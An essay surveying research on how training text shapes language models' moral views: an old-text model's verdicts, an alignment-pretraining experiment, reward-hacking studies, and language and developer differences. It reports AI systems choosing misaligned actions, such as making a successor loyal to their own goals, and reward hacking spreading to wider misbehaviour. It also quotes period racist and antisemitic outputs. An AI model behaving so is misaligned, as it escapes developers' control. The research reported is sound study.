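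The sentence about married women comes from a 1936 Gallup poll, which asked Americans whether they approved of a wife working in business or industry when her husband could support her. The new version began "A married woman taking a paying job", stated that her husband could already support the household, and ended with "is". It contained no moral words, so the model had to supply the judgement. The researchers first asked the model for it in one word, then added that word to the sentence and asked for the reason.

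The sentence says who is acting and that the household has enough money, but not whom the job helps or harms. One model might answer that taking the job is wrong because the woman is taking it from a man with children to feed, and another that it is reasonable because she will have her own money. (These answers are invented, because Yakura and colleagues do not print either model's answer to this sentence.) Both answers assume that losing a livelihood is bad and having an income is good. They differ on whose loss matters and whether a wife has the same claim to a job as a man. They could also differ on a fact, such as whether there are enough jobs for everyone.

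The answers that Yakura and colleagues do print are similar in this respect. One of talkie's answers was that spanking a misbehaving child is justifiable "because it prevents him from doing worse". This compares the child's future with and without the spanking, which is an ordinary way to argue that something helps. Another was that interracial marriage is unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". The couple's happiness is a familiar standard, though the claim about race is a prejudice of the period. Neither answer requires a concept of harm that would seem strange to a modern reader.

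But the researchers selected answers that people today could understand and guess, so a less familiar idea of harm would have been less likely to appear. The models also gave their reasons after their verdicts, so those reasons may not have produced the verdicts.

The disagreement on 10 of the 12 sentences probably overstates how often the two models would disagree about morals in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested topics. They took four of the sentences from survey questions on which American opinion had moved a great deal since the 1970s. Questions about poisoning a neighbour or rescuing a drowning child would presumably produce much more agreement. In 94 of 300 initial samples, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without giving a position, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts.

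The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of old text, because GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, capability and post-training. The paper describes talkie as having no instruction tuning in one place and as instruction-tuned in another, so it is unclear how much Claude's ratings could have affected the answers. Yakura and colleagues recommend comparing talkie with its modern twin in future work, but nobody appears to have published a moral test of the twin.

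Talkie may also represent the opinion of its own period poorly. Yakura and colleagues compared its answers with the oldest available polls and found that it matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are later than talkie's text, and that text over-represents people who could write and get published. The test therefore gives some evidence of how a model trained on old text answers contested questions, but little of what most people thought in 1930.

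### Text about AI, removed and added

A cleaner experiment changed what models read about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, using the same design and nearly the same text:

- The unfiltered model read 500 billion tokens of ordinary web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better material.
- The filtered model read the same kinds of text without most discussion of AI. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the documents in the main training stage, including fiction about evil machines, and the researchers replaced them with other documents from the collection.
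- The misalignment model read the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved badly, which made up about 1% of its training.
- The alignment model read the unfiltered text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems faced the same temptations and behaved well.

Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers and stories. The researchers then told each trained model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the set of questions based on articles, but not those in a second set based on textbooks.

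| Model before post-training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment documents added | 9% | 6% |

The unfiltered model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than the 50% expected from random choice, and the model trained on the misalignment documents was close to 50% on the article questions. The alignment documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations they did not describe. Removing discussion of AI helped less, perhaps because the filtered model's training text contained very little about AI systems facing such decisions.

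Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, which included about 150,000 safety examples. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the alignment model 9%, so the effect of the initial training text persisted through post-training. Adding alignment documents only in the last 1% of the initial training produced a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% produced by including them throughout.

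Bad examples did not have the same lasting effect. After post-training, the misalignment model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, so the small differences could be due to chance, but the fall from 45% to 9% probably isn't.

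The training data for all four models included an enormous amount of text about human lying, loyalty and theft, so the experiment provides little evidence about where those concepts come from. It mainly changed the models' predictions of what an AI assistant would do. Text describing how a kind of agent behaves can affect a model's behavior even if its concept of harm stays the same.

Text can also change what a model takes an action to imply. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of reward hacking, which means cheating to get a high score in training. Cheating could make a model misbehave in other ways too. This wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and bad behaviour. Standard post-training was less effective because it made the model behave safely in conversations but not when carrying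 out tasks.

How much a model's values seem to change can depend on the test. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes training several existing models further on text meant to increase their concern for people, the natural world and AI systems. In Llama and Phi-4 models, the text affected how they divided resources in open-ended tasks much more than how they chose between fixed options. In one Qwen model, an early version of the text affected the fixed choices more. Tice and colleagues' two-option questions could similarly miss some changes and exaggerate others.

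### Differences by language and developer

A single model can also give different verdicts on the same moral problem in different languages. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages. For one set of dilemmas, they compared the models' answers with judgements from speakers of each language. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

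A simple explanation for these figures is that the models have read less Hindi and understand it less well. If a model adopted Hindi speakers' values when someone addressed it in Hindi, it should agree with their judgements much better than these models do.

The reasons the models gave varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues analysed the explanations of the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, and had another language model classify them by ethical theory. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges an action by its overall consequences, was the most common kind in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was more common. They also searched training text for the sources of over 26,000 responses. Only about 3% of the wording matched exactly, so the models were mostly not copying training text. The related passages came from different collections depending on the language,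 but a search like this cannot show that those passages caused the responses.

Models from different developers disagree too. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models from six companies to rate the wrongness of 116 short scenarios, such as a student copying answers in an exam or an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year. The models broadly agreed with a sample of Americans about which kinds of wrongdoing were worse, but most judged cruelty and unfairness more severely than the Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience less severely. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and newer and more capable models were usually further from the human average.

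Post-training may explain much of the resemblance between models from the same company. Levine and colleagues point out that modern models all learn directly or indirectly from the web, so their original training text overlaps a great deal, while each company decides for itself how an assistant should answer. Kirgis considers this explanation consistent with the results but says the study cannot establish it. Companies also choose their own training text, so to separate the two influences, researchers would have to give the same post-training to models trained on different text, as Tice and colleagues did, or different post-training to copies of the same model.

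### Harm, who counts and what is permitted

These results fit the idea that models trained on different text can share a concept of harm but differ on whose harm counts and what people may do. talkie's answer about spanking fits this too. Yakura and colleagues also report that participants who talked to talkie often noticed that it endorsed equality in general but contradicted this in its judgements about particular groups. It could evidently state the principle, and the disagreement was about whom the principle covered.

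Old text can also teach a model to treat a group as a source of harm. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers prompted two of them with a period newspaper phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary. One model produced the stock antisemitic figure of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other invented population statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. Given a neutral opening, the second model wrote an ordinary birth notice. The tavern-keeper passage combines the familiar idea that drunkenness harms a community with a slander about who is responsible. It was a single sample from a leading prompt, so it shows what the model could produce but not how often.

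talkie has drawn similar complaints. Múlt-kor's *Kirekesztő, rasszista és szexista lett a levéltári anyagokon betanított mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), an article in a Hungarian history magazine, reports that Jacob Polay, Chloë Farr and Jessica Jack found serious historical and methodological distortions in the model. The headline calls it exclusionary, racist and sexist. These are mostly faults in how a model treats groups of people. They do not suggest that it fails to understand what it is to be hurt.

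The distinction works best for bodily injury. Nearly everyone who has written about a broken leg has treated it as bad for the injured person, so models trained on text from any period should treat it the same way. The distinction works less well when harm depends on rights. Suppose an employer dismisses a woman because she has married. She is worse off than when she had the job. But a writer who thought the job was never rightfully hers might say she had lost nothing she was entitled to, and a model trained on such writing might not describe the dismissal as harm at all. In this case the baseline for harm depends on a view about who counts, so changing the text could change both together.

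Models also don't seem to use separate mechanisms for moral verdicts and judgements of what is good or bad for a person. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) found that the same internal components affect both. A proper test of the distinction would ask talkie and its twin, for each story, whether someone ended up worse off and whether anyone did wrong. If the distinction is right, the two models' answers should differ much more on the second question, except in stories where the loss depends on a disputed right.

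### Removing talk of minds or morals

All these models learned from text in which people wrote freely about what others wanted, believed and deserved. A stronger test would remove such writing and check what the model could still work out from descriptions of events. No published study seems to have removed talk of minds or morals from training text.

Removing human testimony about agents, goals and harm would be much harder than removing talk of AI. Tice and colleagues could discard whole documents because fewer than a tenth of them contained blocked terms. But words such as "want", "think" and "hope" appear in almost every novel and newspaper, so researchers would have to delete or rewrite individual sentences. They would also have to handle words that combine a description with a verdict, such as "murder", "steal" and "bully". A search for post-1930 facts missed Roosevelt's presidency,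 and attitudes are harder to identify than facts.

Some testimony would remain even if a filter removed every explicit mention of belief, desire or wrong. "She waited until the guard had turned away, then climbed the fence" mentions none of these, yet its writer chose those details because of what the woman was trying to do. If a model trained only on such sentences could predict what people would do when mistaken, or distinguish helping from hindering, it would not have needed explicit statements about minds. It would still have depended on writers to select what mattered, which Sergey Levine thinks is the advantage text has over film.

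A model trained on text without mental vocabulary might fail false-belief stories just because the deletions had damaged the text. To check for this, researchers could train a second model on text with an equal number of deletions on some other subject, such as weather or colour. If only the first model failed, explicit talk of minds probably matters for learning about beliefs from text. The stories would have to avoid "thinks" and "knows", since the first model could otherwise fail simply because it had never seen those words.
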